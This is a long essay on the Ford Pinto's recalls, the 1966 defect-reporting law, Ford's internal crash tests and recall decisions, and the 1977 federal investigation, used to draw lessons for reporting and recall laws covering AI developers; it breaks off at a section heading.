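# Defect reporting and recall for AI systems: what the Ford Pinto record shows

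## Defect reports, recalls and the first two Pinto recalls

A defect-reporting law requires a manufacturer to tell a regulator, its customers or both when it learns that its product is dangerous. American car makers have been subject to such a law since 1966. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have reporting laws for some developers of artificial intelligence, and legislators are debating broader ones. Supporters expect that a duty to report known failures will get them disclosed earlier. The history of the Ford Pinto provides a good deal of the evidence on when that expectation holds.

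The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford sold in North America from September 1970 until 1980. Ford recalled it twice within seven months of the launch, first for a sticking accelerator and then for a fire risk in the engine's air filter. Ford did not recall it for its fuel tank, which could leak when another vehicle hit the car from behind, until 1978. The company, the car and, for the most part, the duty to report were the same in all three cases, so the difference in timing must come from the kind of fault, the evidence it left, or the point at which the law required Ford to report it.

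### What a reporting law has to settle

A *defect* is a fault in design, manufacture or performance that creates an unreasonable safety risk. Under American vehicle law, a car can have a defect even if it meets every safety standard. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* lists failure to meet a standard and "a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety" as separate grounds for government action. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards and investigates defects. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Program* (1971), a monthly list of test results, records that the Pinto passed the head-restraint standard in February 1971. A month later, Ford recalled almost every Pinto on the road for a fault under the hood, which a head-restraint test does not check.

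In a *recall*, a maker tells owners about a defect and offers a remedy. The maker may start the recall, or an authority may require it. In a car recall, the owner usually gets a letter and drives to a dealer rather than sending the car back to the factory.

A *defect report* is one of several kinds of report that go to government. A maker must file it once the maker or the regulator has decided that a defect exists. Under the present statute, OpenJurist's *49 USC 30118*, a maker must notify the government when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. Ford's letter to NHTSA of 15 June 1978 about the Pinto's fuel tank is an example of a defect report, since Ford wrote that it "has decided to recall" the cars. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, later sent NHTSA a copy of that letter to show that Ford had recalled a car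 that met the federal fuel-system standard.

An *early-warning report* is a regular report of deaths, injuries, claims and complaints that a manufacturer must file whether or not anyone has decided that a defect exists. American car makers did not have to file these until after the Firestone tire failures of 2000, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2013) still separates the rules for them from the rules for recalls. An *incident report*, the form most AI laws use, describes a single harmful or dangerous event.

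These reports differ in their *trigger*, the fact or decision that starts the duty to report. A defect report is due once the company decides that a defect exists, an early-warning report is due on a set date, and an incident report is due after an event. The choice of trigger matters a great deal when a company would rather not report, because it can control its own decisions far more easily than reporting dates or accidents.

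Any reporting regime has to settle eight things, including what triggers a report. The table lists them and shows how each was handled under the 1966 Act, which applied to Ford when the Pinto went on sale.

| Part | Question | Answer in September 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the duty? | The maker discovers a defect and determines in good faith that it relates to safety |
| Who decides | Whose judgment counts? | The maker's first; the Secretary could overrule it after hearing the maker |
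| Deadline | How soon? | A "reasonable time" after discovery, with no number of days |
| Evidence | What must the maker hand over? | Copies of what it sent to dealers and purchasers; other records and data if the Secretary required them |
| Checking | Who can test the maker's account? | Federal officers could enter plants, inspect records and test cars |
| Remedy | Must the maker repair the fault? | Not for owners; the notice only had to state the measures for repair |
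| Penalty | What does silence cost? | Up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series |
| Publicity | Who else finds out? | The public, so far as the Secretary thought disclosure useful, minus most trade secrets |

### Ford's duty when the Pinto went on sale

Section 113 of the Act required Ford to notify people of a defect only once it had discovered the defect and concluded that it affected safety. Ford had to reach that conclusion "in good faith", which ruled out dishonesty but not delay or honest error. The time allowed for notification began at the discovery rather than the conclusion, so a manufacturer that knew of a defect and put off deciding whether it affected safety was in theory already late. But the Act set no number of days, and to enforce the deadline the government would have had to prove both when the company knew and how long was too long.

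The U.S. Congress defined motor vehicle safety to cover both the risk of accidents and the risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". The law therefore applied from the start to a fuel tank that failed only in a crash, so no gap in that definition delayed the 1978 recall.

The government had much less information. Section 113 required Ford to send the Secretary (of Commerce in the 1966 text, of Transportation by 1970) a copy of all notices, bulletins and other communications to dealers or purchasers about any defect, including defects with no bearing on safety. Even a routine repair bulletin could therefore alert an attentive official to a problem. But the section did not cover complaints from owners, damage claims or crash-test results. The Secretary could demand records and technical data under section 112, but officials first had to know what to ask for.

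The Secretary could also act on a suspected defect without the maker's agreement. The Secretary first had to send the maker findings and supporting information and let it argue that the fault did not affect safety, and only then could direct it to write to purchasers. The government therefore had to build its case largely without the maker's files.

Each car counted as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1,000. This would have been a serious threat without the ceiling, but a maker reached the $400,000 maximum after 400 cars, and further cars added nothing to the fine. If Ford had concealed a fault in roughly 216,000 Pintos, the number in NHTSA's file for the March 1971 recall, the largest possible fine would have been about $1.85 a car. Fear of this fine seems unlikely to have moved a company of Ford's size. Lawsuits and lost sales probably put more pressure on it.

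### Free repair and the defect-report rule came later

The 1966 Act required manufacturers to notify buyers of defects by certified mail but not to pay for repairs, so an owner could be billed for the work. Dealers had better protection. If a defect came to light before the dealer sold a car, section 111 required the manufacturer to buy the car back, or to supply the parts and pay for the work. Either way, the manufacturer also owed the dealer at least 1 percent of the price for each month of delay.

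The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 changed that. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), President Gerald Ford announced that the amendments set up procedures for the remedy and recall of certain defective vehicles "without any charge to the owner". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's report of May 1973, which is in the White House file on the bill, the Senate had voted for free repair in 1969 but gave up the clause in negotiations with the House, in exchange for the industry's assurance that makers would pay for all safety repairs anyway.

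The committee judged that makers mostly kept this promise, but it named two breaches. In November 1971 NHTSA declared that the heaters of 1960–68 Chevrolet Corvairs leaked poisonous fumes into the cabin, and General Motors left some 680,000 owners to pay $150 to $200 each. A year later Volkswagen refused to pay for loose windshield wipers on its 1949–69 cars. It had the names of only 220,000 of about 3.7 million owners, so it could not send letters to roughly 94 percent of them.

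The committee also had figures on how owners responded when repairs were free. Where the maker paid, about 75 percent of the owners who received a notice had the car inspected and, if necessary, repaired. For the Corvair heater, which owners had to pay to fix, the response was 7.6 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Corvairs were between three and eleven years old and many people will not spend $200 on an old car, or bother with it at all. Still, age alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The response rate also matters for what a reporting law can achieve, because even a defect that the whole country knows about remains dangerous while owners keep driving unrepaired cars.

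Part 573 of the federal transportation regulations, titled Defect Reports, came between the Act and the amendments. It required makers to send NHTSA quarterly reports on their notification campaigns. In *FMVSR Interpretation*, a letter to a firm that had asked about the rule, Schneider (1971) of NHTSA gave its effective date as 1 October 1971, citing a Federal Register notice of 11 August. Three days after that letter, Schneider told another company that NHTSA had extended the date and that makers could use any form they liked.

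Neither of the early Pinto recalls fell under Part 573. Ford announced the second six months before the rule took effect, and Schneider confirmed that quarterly reports need not cover campaigns from before October 1971. The duty under section 113 to send copies of notices still applied to both recalls, and NHTSA could ask about past campaigns. Even if the new rule had applied, it would have changed little, because there was no campaign to report on until the maker or the Secretary had determined that a safety defect existed.

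### The accelerator and the air filter

On 30 October 1970, seven weeks after the launch, Ford announced the recall of 26,000 early Pintos with the 1,600 cc engine, the smaller of the two available. The next day's Chicago Tribune reported that Ford had found that a throttle opened more than halfway might not close when the driver released the pedal. In 1971, the Associated Press attributed the recall to complaints about sticking pedals. Both accounts could be right if drivers complained first and Ford's engineers then traced the cause, but that sequence is an inference.

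The second recall was much larger. On 29 March 1971 Ford announced that it would modify all the Pintos it had built through 19 March. Fuel vapor could collect in the air cleaner, which houses the engine's air filter, and a backfire, in which flame travels backward through the carburetor, could ignite it. James Mateja of the Chicago Tribune reported that Ford had discovered the danger by investigating complaints and that a Ford spokesman would not give the cost of the recall.

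Mateja reported 204,000 cars in the United States, 13,000 in Canada and 2,500 overseas, or about 220,000 in all. The Associated Press reported about 165,000 American owners, a number that may leave out cars that dealers had not yet sold. The entry in NHTSA's data, which a commercial site reproduces under the heading *Fuel:carburetor:unknown type:cleaner*, lists 215,823 vehicles. These differences explain why accounts of the Pinto disagree about the size of the recall, but they don't affect the argument.

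Accounts also disagree about dates. The accelerator recall was in 1970, but many accounts place both recalls in 1971, perhaps because the cars were 1971 models. Neither recall concerned the fuel tank. The second is easy to confuse with the tank problem because it also addressed a risk of burning fuel, but that fire would have started in the engine compartment at the front of the car, without a collision.

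The Pinto had already been recalled once before the accelerator recall. Justia's *FORD PINTO 1971* reproduces a NHTSA entry for a campaign of 22 September 1970, eleven days after the launch, covering 4,188 vehicles whose certification labels gave the build date as August 1971 instead of August 1970. Ford replaced the labels. Another campaign followed in June 1971. According to Justia, it covered 4,225 cars, built in May and June, whose brake fluid might have contained a little gasoline, which could damage rubber parts in the brakes. Ford had dealers flush and refill the system. Counting the fuel tank recall, there were five recalls in all, which matches the count in *1971 FORD PINTO*, a page of recall data for that model year.

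Recalls on this scale were routine for Ford. *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 1970* lists ten, covering about 256,000 vehicles, and *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 1971* lists eighteen, covering about 348,000. The Pinto air cleaner recall accounts for more than three-fifths of the 1971 total, while a recall over brake fluid covered only 46 vehicles. Ford's willingness to recall so few vehicles shows that it was not averse to recalls in general, which makes the long wait over the fuel tank harder to explain by corporate character alone.

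These two cases don't show whether section 113 or Ford's own interests produced the early recalls. According to NHTSA's files, the accelerator report arrived on 10 November 1970, eleven days after Ford's public announcement, and the air-cleaner report arrived on 6 April 1971, eight days after the announcement of that recall. Ford may have telephoned NHTSA earlier, and its engineers may have worked faster because they knew the company would have to notify owners. But Ford also had strong reasons of its own to fix a new model whose throttle could stick open.

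### Why these faults came out quickly

The recall entries give the number of cars, but not how many throttles had stuck, how many air cleaners had burned, whether anyone was hurt or what each repair cost. Any explanation of Ford's speed is therefore partly inference, though some of it is fairly well supported.

Both faults appeared without a crash. A driver whose accelerator sticks usually gets home and calls the dealer. The car is intact and a mechanic can work the linkage by hand, so the field report (an account of a failure in use that reaches the maker from dealers, staff, insurers or customers) can largely identify the cause. The newspaper accounts directly support part of this, since they mention complaints in both recalls. A fault that appears only when another car strikes from behind produces fewer reports, and the collision itself is another possible explanation for each failure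 reported.

Both defects were also limited in scope. The accelerator problem affected cars with one particular engine. The air-cleaner problem affected one assembly, and Ford could limit that recall to cars built through 19 March, ten days before it told the public. The dates suggest, though they don't prove, that the factory had begun fitting a corrected part by then. If so, Ford had a remedy before it announced the defect and could announce both together.

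The evidence is thinnest on cost, because the spokesman said nothing about it. Adjusting a throttle linkage or modifying an air cleaner is a small repair, and Ford was willing to do it on more than 200,000 cars within weeks. The Corvair heater case also suggests that cost affected how readily manufacturers acted. At $150 to $200 for each of 680,000 cars, General Motors would have paid between $102 million and $136 million if it had covered every repair. Heaters of that design had been in use since the early 1960s, and drivers had complained about the fumes for some time, but owners received notice only after NHTSA's finding in late 1971.

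Finally, both problems were clearly defects. An accelerator should not stay down when the driver lifts off, and an air filter should not catch fire. Ford's staff could make the good-faith determination in section 113 without a federal standard, a crash test or a theory of acceptable risk. For the fuel tank, they would have had to decide how severe a rear impact a small car should withstand, and engineers, companies and regulators disagreed about that.

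The Volkswagen wiper recall shows that a fault can have the features on this list and still be disclosed late. A set screw that works loose is discrete, visible without a crash and indisputably a fault, and the repair probably cost little per car. Yet the defect notice came in 1972, for cars that went back to 1949. Part of that delay predates the 1966 Act. The rest may be due to the number of cars, their age, or the fact that most owners couldn't be traced. Ford, by contrast, was dealing with a new model in the middle of its first selling season, and nearly every car still belonged to its first buyer. The features of a fault make early disclosure easier, but the maker's commercial position probably matters too, and in the winter of 1970 both favored early disclosure by Ford.

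### Recall when the maker runs the software

Many AI companies run their models on their own servers, so they can replace a faulty version for every user at once. This removes the hardest part of a car recall, which is getting owners to bring their cars in. A recall of such software might mean correcting the running system, going back to an earlier version, switching off one function or withdrawing the whole model, a step for which the EU AI Act has its own rules. Car makers in 1970 had to notify customers of a defect but did not have to remedy it. With hosted software the problem is reversed, because the company can fix a fault without telling users, who may never learn that it existed or that they relied on the product while it was there. A new version also doesn't undo what the old one did. Code that it wrote stays in other companies' products, files that it deleted stay deleted, and any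 copies that customers have downloaded keep running outside the maker's control. A duty to recall such software would need to require notice even when the repair takes a minute, and to cover the damage already done as well as the faulty version.

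## What Ford knew about the Pinto fuel tank before 1977

More than a year before the Pinto went on sale, Ford's engineers saw a fuel tank mounted like the Pinto's break open in a rear-impact test. The Ford staff who recommended recalls did not learn of such tests until some time between 1973 and 1975, and NHTSA probably did not learn of them until its 1977 investigation. Insurers, accident investigators and injured people's lawyers had other parts of the evidence. Hardly any of these people had a legal duty to tell the government what they knew.

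### How the tank failed

The Pinto's sheet-metal fuel tank held about 11 gallons and sat under the back of the car, between the rear axle and the bumper. A rear-end collision crumples the back of the body and pushes the tank forward, and the Pinto had little room for that. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a fatal Pinto fire in 1972, the California Court of Appeal put this "crush space" at 9 or 10 inches. The differential housing, the casing for the gears that turn the rear wheels, was in front of the tank and had a flange and a line of exposed bolt heads that could puncture a tank driven against them.

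Fuel could also escape through the filler pipe. *1978* (2006), a chapter on the Pinto in the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, explains that Ford attached the pipe to the inside of the left rear body panel and slid its lower end into a sealed hole in the tank. If the tank and the panel moved by different amounts in a crash, the pipe could pull out of the tank. Gasoline then sprayed over a wide area rather than pouring out as it did from a puncture. Ford's 1978 letter to owners, in the file that Ditlow sent to NHTSA, lists the same two failures, a disconnected filler pipe and punctures in the tank's front face.

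The tank could break in a collision even if every part was well made, because the weakness was in the layout that all early Pintos shared. A mechanic with the car on a lift could see that layout, but could not tell by looking how low a collision speed would be enough to break the tank.

The appeal court was reviewing a verdict against Ford, so it had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor. This matters little for its findings on the bolts and the inches of crush space, but more for its comparisons with other cars. The judges called the Pinto's bumper less substantial than any other American car's. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), citing the law professor Gary Schwartz, notes that a prosecution witness in Ford's later criminal trial thought it was about the same as those on the AMC Gremlin, Chevrolet Vega and Dodge Colt, and that all four were bad.

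People outside Ford had already argued for putting the tank above the rear axle. According to Alexander Law's *GM Gas Tank Fires*, a history by a plaintiffs' law firm, the contractor Fairchild Hiller called this the safest place in a public report to the Department of Transportation in September 1967. UCLA researchers, whom Ford partly paid, made the same recommendation. The court described this position as the preferred practice for small cars in Europe and Japan. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published 1992), by Dennis Gioia, who became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, describes a tank behind the axle as standard industry practice at the time.

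Ford decided against putting the tank above the axle partly because it would take up luggage space and didn't suit the hatchback, and Ford wanted one layout across the different versions. Harold MacDonald, who oversaw the design, also thought the higher position was more dangerous because luggage could pierce the tank and the fuel would be closer to the passengers. Engineers therefore openly disagreed about the general risk of the layout before Ford had built any Pintos.

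### Nine years to a rear-impact standard

Standard 301, the federal rule on fuel leaks in crashes, took effect in January 1968. At first it covered only frontal impacts, and limited how much fuel a car could leak when it hit a barrier at 30 mph. The government had announced in October 1967 that it would add rear-end tests, but it then kept changing the speed, the type of barrier and the starting date.

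| Stage | Rear-impact test | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, October 1967 | Rear-end collision test, speed not yet set | Not yet set |
| Proposal, January 1969 | Moving barrier hits the car at 20 mph | Built from January 1970 |
| Proposal, August 1970 | Car hits a fixed barrier at 20 mph, later 30 mph | 20 mph for 1972; 30 mph from January 1973 |
| Final standard | Moving barrier hits the car at 30 mph | Built from September 1976 (1977 models) |

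The change from a moving to a fixed barrier made the test much harder. A car of mass *m* that backs into a rigid wall at speed *v* absorbs all of its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². If a rigid barrier of the same mass strikes the parked car at *v*, the two move together at half that speed and keep half the energy, so the car absorbs only ¼*mv*². In this simple model, a 20 mph fixed-barrier test is about as severe as a 28 mph moving-barrier test. The difference is smaller if the barrier is heavier than the car. The final 30 mph moving-barrier test was therefore at least as hard as the 20 mph fixed-barrier test, but a good deal easier than the 30 mph fixed-barrier test.

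Ford publicly supported the January 1969 proposal but joined the rest of the industry in opposing the tougher one of August 1970. A few months after the Pinto's launch, Ford decided that its 1973 models would meet the test proposed in 1969, although no law required this.

Accounts differ on who caused the delay. The textbook chapter, which relies heavily on the 1977 magazine exposé, blames Ford. It says Ford argued first that fires were a minor problem and then that rear-end collisions rarely caused them, and that NHTSA answered each argument with more studies. NHTSA concluded from one round of analysis that rear-end collisions were seven and a half times as likely as frontal ones to spill fuel. But NHTSA's own program plans also put the standard off until September 1976 at the earliest, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973), a newsletter from the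 insurers' research body.

No federal rear-impact standard was in force for Pintos built before September 1976, but Ford still had a duty to give notice of defects. Its staff had to decide for themselves what counted as a defect in a rear-end crash, and their nearest benchmark was the company's own 20 mph target.

### What Ford's crash tests found

Most of the test details come from the textbook chapter, which takes them from Lee Strobel, author of a book on Ford's criminal trial. The appeal court's opinion independently supports the account of failures at 21 mph.

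| Date | Car | Rear impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1969 | Ford Capri, altered to resemble the planned Pinto | Backward into a wall, 17.8 mph | Tank welds split, filler pipe pulled out, tank fell off the car |
| Early 1969 | Altered Capris, two tests | Moving barrier, 21 mph | Leaks from the filler opening or from punctures |
| Late 1970 | Production Pinto | Backward into a wall, about 21 mph | Filler pipe pulled out, bolt punctured the tank, both doors jammed |
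| 15 December 1970 | Pinto | Moving barrier, 19.5 mph | Filler pipe pulled out, fuel escaped, left door jammed |
| Early 1971 | Tank lined with a rubber bladder | Into a wall, 26 mph | No spill |
| Early 1971 | Pinto with two added side rails | Backward into a wall, 21 mph | No leak, much less damage |

The table is incomplete. Some accounts name the Ford Maverick rather than the Capri as the car Ford altered. Gioia counts 11 test cars, 8 of which had potentially catastrophic ruptures. Ford had modified each of the other three in some way to protect the tank.

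In the December 1970 test, the filler pipe came out at 19.5 mph, just under the speed of the moving-barrier test that Ford had publicly supported and was adopting as its own target. Ford could reasonably object that the fixed-barrier test was too severe, but that objection doesn't apply to a leak in the milder moving-barrier test.

According to the court, Ford ran the tests to check the fuel system in rear-end accidents and to see whether the Pinto would meet the proposed rule. In a November 1970 report on a 21.5 mph test, probably the wall test in the table, Ford also said it wanted to develop a test procedure that would give baseline data. The engineers recorded "excessive fuel tank leakage" but did not record a finding that the car was unsafe. They considered a wall impact at that speed roughly equal to a 35 mph collision between cars, and some thought real accidents would rarely be so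 violent.

Ford's engineers also worked out how to reduce the leaks. A polyethylene shield between the tank and the differential would have cost an estimated $0.22 a car, the side rails $2.40, a foam-filled double tank $5 and the rubber bladder $6. Some engineers doubted that the foam and the bladder would hold up in daily use. The shield and the rails were more conventional, and a polyethylene shield was later part of the 1978 recall repair. Executives turned down all these changes for the cars then in production. According to Schwartz, they decided in October 1971 to wait until NHTSA had settled on a standard.

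Danley notes that Ford strengthened the body of the 1973 Pinto with lengthwise side members. These were probably much the same part as the $2.40 rails. Ford left the earlier cars as they were. It had built about 833,000 Pintos in 1971 and 1972, so adding rails to all of them at the factory would have cost about $2 million, and fitting them to finished cars would have cost far more. Improving new cars did not by itself oblige Ford to explain to NHTSA what had been wrong with the old ones.

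It is less clear how far up the company this knowledge went. According to the textbook chapter, the results went to a product meeting chaired by two vice presidents. The chapter also cites testimony by Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, that top management knew of the danger and went ahead. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the outcome came from the routine work of separate departments. Both accounts may be largely right. Senior managers could have seen the leaks and approved the car without anyone asking whether the leaks amounted to a safety defect, and the notification duty depended on that conclusion.

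NHTSA probably had none of these results before 1977, although Ford could have included test data in its comments on the proposed standard. The engineer H. P. Snider's report on the wall test was marked "confidential", and Gioia writes that the test reports came to light much later. NHTSA's file on the Pinto contains Ford's report of November 1970, but the agency opened that file in 1977.

NHTSA had invited car makers to comment on a rear-impact test, so it had good reason to think they were running such tests. It could have used its powers under the 1966 Act to ask for the results.

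### The recall office votes twice

Gioia joined Ford in 1972 and became field recall coordinator in the summer of 1973. He took over about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them for safety, and also watched incoming reports for new faults. A few of these reports were about Pintos "lighting up", in a field representative's words, in rear-end accidents at apparently very low speeds.

A fault counted as a problem only if it came up often or had a directly traceable cause. The Pinto fires met neither condition. One report included photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. It disturbed Gioia, but he filed it without flagging it. The Pinto was a minor problem by the standards of the office, which a colleague said had time only to put out the big fires and "spit on the little ones".

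The two tests worked for faults like the sticking accelerator of 1970 but were badly suited to a fuel tank that failed only in a collision, where the fire also destroyed much of the physical evidence. A recall office that waits for frequent reports of such a fault will act only after more people have died, unless someone else can identify the cause. Ford's test engineers had found punctured tanks and identified a bolt as the cause, but the recall staff didn't know that.

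Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected failed parts and vehicles. The sight shook him, and he asked his department to consider a recall although he still had little evidence on file. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending one. The group did not know about the pre-production crash tests.

When people inside the company learned of those tests, the group reopened the case, now with the evidence of a cause that the file had lacked. But it compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars and found that many of them also crumpled badly at fairly low speeds. In Gioia's words, the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot", and the other cars' tanks ruptured at speeds not much higher. The group, including Gioia, again voted against a recall.

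At the first review, the group did nothing because it thought it had too little evidence of a defect. At the second, it had the evidence but still did nothing because it judged the risk normal for a small car. That judgment was not absurd, since buyers accept some extra danger in a light car and no standard set a limit. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any hazard that competitors shared, even though a whole class of cars can carry an unreasonable risk.

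Gioia wrote nearly twenty years later about votes he had come to regret, and he may misremember in his own favor what the group knew and when. But he admits voting against a recall even with the crash test results in front of him. He also recalls that during the 1973 oil crisis, the Pinto was one of the few Fords that suited the market. He doesn't remember this openly influencing him, but it may still have influenced him or others.

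The votes also had a legal effect, because without a finding of a defect Ford had nothing to report to owners or the government. The government would have needed the crash tests to argue that Ford was already late in reporting one.

Ford's legal office forbade public use of the word "problem", even in service bulletins, because it might sound like an admission of fault. Staff wrote "condition" instead. Ford copied its dealer bulletins to the government, so this wording may also have made them less useful to officials looking for dangerous faults.

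### The cost memo was about rollovers

The best-known document in the case is a 1973 Ford memo that put a dollar value on human life. The memo did not compare the cost of paying for deaths with the cost of fixing the Pinto's tank, although Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) and many later accounts say Ford calculated that paying would be cheaper.

E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby of Ford's Environmental and Safety Engineering division wrote it for submission to NHTSA, in support of Ford's objections to part of the proposed Standard 301. They considered fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over, a different kind of accident from a rear-end collision. They assumed a repair costing $11 on each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States:

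- Cost: 12.5 million × $11 = about $137 million.
- Benefit: (180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 serious burn injuries × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) = about $49.5 million.

The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA, which estimated in 1972 that a road death cost society $200,725, including $173,300 in lost future productivity and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. It was not an estimate of what Ford would pay in court. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of Schwartz's findings, the memo dealt with American cars in general, not specifically with Pintos or Fords. Ford built about 485,000 Pintos in 1973, less than 4 percent of the vehicles in the calculation.

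The memo also came too late to fit the usual story. Ford had launched the Pinto three years earlier and rejected the early fixes in 1971, so the memo cannot explain either decision. The textbook chapter still presents it as an analysis of redesigning the Pinto, and Gioia does much the same. Gioia was working in Ford's recall office in the year of the memo but took the figures from the magazine article, which fits other evidence that the recall group had never seen the memo.

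Cost still mattered to Ford. It had priced repairs for the Pinto's tank in 1971, and executives had declined to pay for them. In the memo, Ford opposed a safety rule by arguing that too few people would burn to justify spending $11 a vehicle, an argument many readers will find cold. But Ford prepared the memo to persuade the regulator, so it is poor evidence that Ford was hiding something from the regulator.

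### What people outside Ford knew

In spring 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran six new cars into the backs of six others at 36 to 40 mph. Each struck car was stationary with its brakes on, its engine running, its headlights lit and a full tank of fuel. The fuel tanks of all six struck cars failed. A Datsun 610 hit the Pinto at 38.5 mph, and the Pinto's differential housing tore a corner of its tank, which leaked more than a quart of gasoline a minute, or roughly 25 ounces by weight. Standard 301 would allow one ounce a minute for most of its half-hour check after a 30 mph test. The Pinto did not catch fire, but a Toyota Corona in another of the tests did, though the testers had done nothing to ignite it.

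William Haddon of the institute showed films of the crashes at a House hearing. By the end of May 1973, members of Congress and the Department of Transportation could know that the Pinto's differential could tear its tank. They could not learn from this test that the fuel system had leaked in Ford's own tests at around 20 mph. Every struck car had failed, including a Chevrolet Vega whose tank ruptured on the bracket of its own shock absorber, so the films were better evidence for a general standard than for recalling one model.

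Haddon told the committee that the Department of Transportation had been warned for years. A study partly paid for by the department had found fuel leaks or fire in about one in 24 collisions in the Los Angeles area. In 1971 the National Transportation Safety Board urged NHTSA and carmakers to develop tanks that would lose less fuel in a crash. It repeated the advice in 1972 after a fire in a collision at an estimated 15 to 20 mph. These warnings concerned cars in general, so NHTSA could have answered them by finishing Standard 301 without ever examining the Pinto.

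Lawyers had evidence about particular crashes. In March 1973 a law firm told the Department of Transportation about a woman who was badly burned when her Ford Cortina, a small imported model, exploded after another car hit it from behind. The firm asked whether any federal standard covered the safety of gasoline tanks. Its letter survives with the agency's file copy of Carter (1973), in *FMVSS Interpretation*. The car was not a Pinto, but the letter shows that news of such fires could reach the government because a lawyer happened to write in with a question.

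In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA for a Pinto recall, the first formal request for one, based on reports from attorneys. According to the Center's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, the reports described three deaths and four serious injuries in low- to moderate-speed collisions. NHTSA considered this too little evidence to open a defect investigation. The Center says the petition "languished" at the agency until 1977.

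NHTSA's caution was partly understandable. Ford had built about 1.3 million Pintos by the end of 1973, so the petition described one death or serious injury for roughly every 190,000 cars. Reports from attorneys are also a selected sample, since attorneys hear about the accidents that might lead to a lawsuit. NHTSA had no national figures to check whether Pintos burned more often than similar cars. Its Fatal Accident Reporting System, a database of deadly crashes, began only in 1975. Even then, it did not distinguish between people killed by fire and people who would have died of the impact.

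The petition named a specific part and how it could fail, and the institute had filmed a torn Pinto tank less than a year before. Three deaths were too few to prove a defect, but enough to justify asking Ford for its crash tests and field reports. Nobody outside the company could have strengthened the petition much without them.

Some of Ford's internal papers reached the public before 1977. Gioia credits the columnists Anderson and Whitten with revealing internal memos on the tank in 1976, and Danley lists a Washington Post item of 30 December that year headlined "Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank". By then plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing suits against Ford. The item did not lead to a recall, and NHTSA did not open its investigation until August 1977.

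### Which facts were secret

| Evidence before 1977 | Who had it | Did anyone have to give it to NHTSA? |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the tank and bolts | Anyone who looked under the car | No |
| Leaks at about 20 mph, and the price of repairs | Ford's engineers and managers; the recall group later learned of the tests | Only if NHTSA demanded the records |
| Field reports of burned Pintos | Ford's recall office | Only if NHTSA demanded them |
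| Comparison with competitors' cars | Ford's recall group | Only if NHTSA demanded it |
| Torn tank at 38.5 mph | The public, from May 1973 | No, but the institute published it |
| Three deaths and four serious injuries | Attorneys, the Center and, from April 1974, NHTSA | No, the Center volunteered it |
| National count of fatal Pinto fires | Nobody until the crash database began in 1975 | Not applicable |

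The most important secret was the impact speed at which the tank leaked. An investigator who knew it could have treated the few known deaths, which otherwise looked like the occasional result of hitting a small car hard, as examples of a failure that Ford had already reproduced. By Gioia's account, the field reports would have added only slightly to the count.

In the spring of 1974, nobody had put all the evidence together. Ford's engineers had the crash tests, Gioia had his file of fires, and NHTSA had the petition and access to the institute's films. Each piece was easier to dismiss on its own. Ford's recall group came closest to combining them when it reviewed the field reports alongside the crash tests, but it did so privately and decided that the Pinto was too similar to its competitors to recall.

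## The federal investigation and the recall of 1978

A lawsuit and a magazine article brought Ford's crash tests to public attention. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when he was severely burned in a Pinto fire in California in 1972, and his lawyers obtained internal Ford papers while preparing for trial. They gave a copy of the 1973 cost memo to Mark Dowie, a writer for Mother Jones. Dowie also used the files of the Center for Auto Safety, which held material from other lawyers suing Ford. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that Harley Copp, the former Ford executive, later told Gary Schwartz that he had been a major source too. NHTSA could have demanded the crash-test reports from Ford at any time, but private lawyers and a reporter sought them first.

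In August 1977, Dowie reported in Mother Jones that Ford had crash-tested the Pinto more than 40 times, and that the tank had ruptured in every test above 25 mph unless Ford had specially altered the car's structure. He based this on internal Ford documents, and also wrote that Ford officials had denied under oath that they had crash-tested the car.

The death toll in the article had no such support, and Dowie named no source for it. He wrote that "by conservative estimates" Pinto crashes had burned to death 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and that the number could be as high as 900. He also predicted 70 or more deaths a year in the future, about the same rate as 500 deaths over seven years. An exhibit that Schwartz cites allows a rough check. It shows 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos in use, or about 14 a year for the two million Pintos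 that Dowie counted on the road. That total covers all directions of impact and includes deaths caused by the collision rather than the fire. The average accident would have had to kill five people to reach Dowie's 70 deaths a year. Ford replied on 9 September with a news release that used NHTSA's data to give very different numbers.

On 10 August, Dowie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a press conference in Washington. Nader and the Center for Auto Safety resubmitted the 1974 petition the same day, and the magazine printed a coupon that readers could mail to NHTSA. NHTSA began to investigate the next day, in what became case C7-38. *Polishing up the Pinto* gives different dates, 15 August to 13 September, for an inquiry with another number, so a short preliminary inquiry may have come before the formal case. By either account, NHTSA acted within a week on a petition it had not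 acted on for forty months. The Center also credits publicity over Grimshaw's damages award with prompting the investigation, but the jury did not make that award until February 1978, six months after the investigation began.

### What it took to open a case

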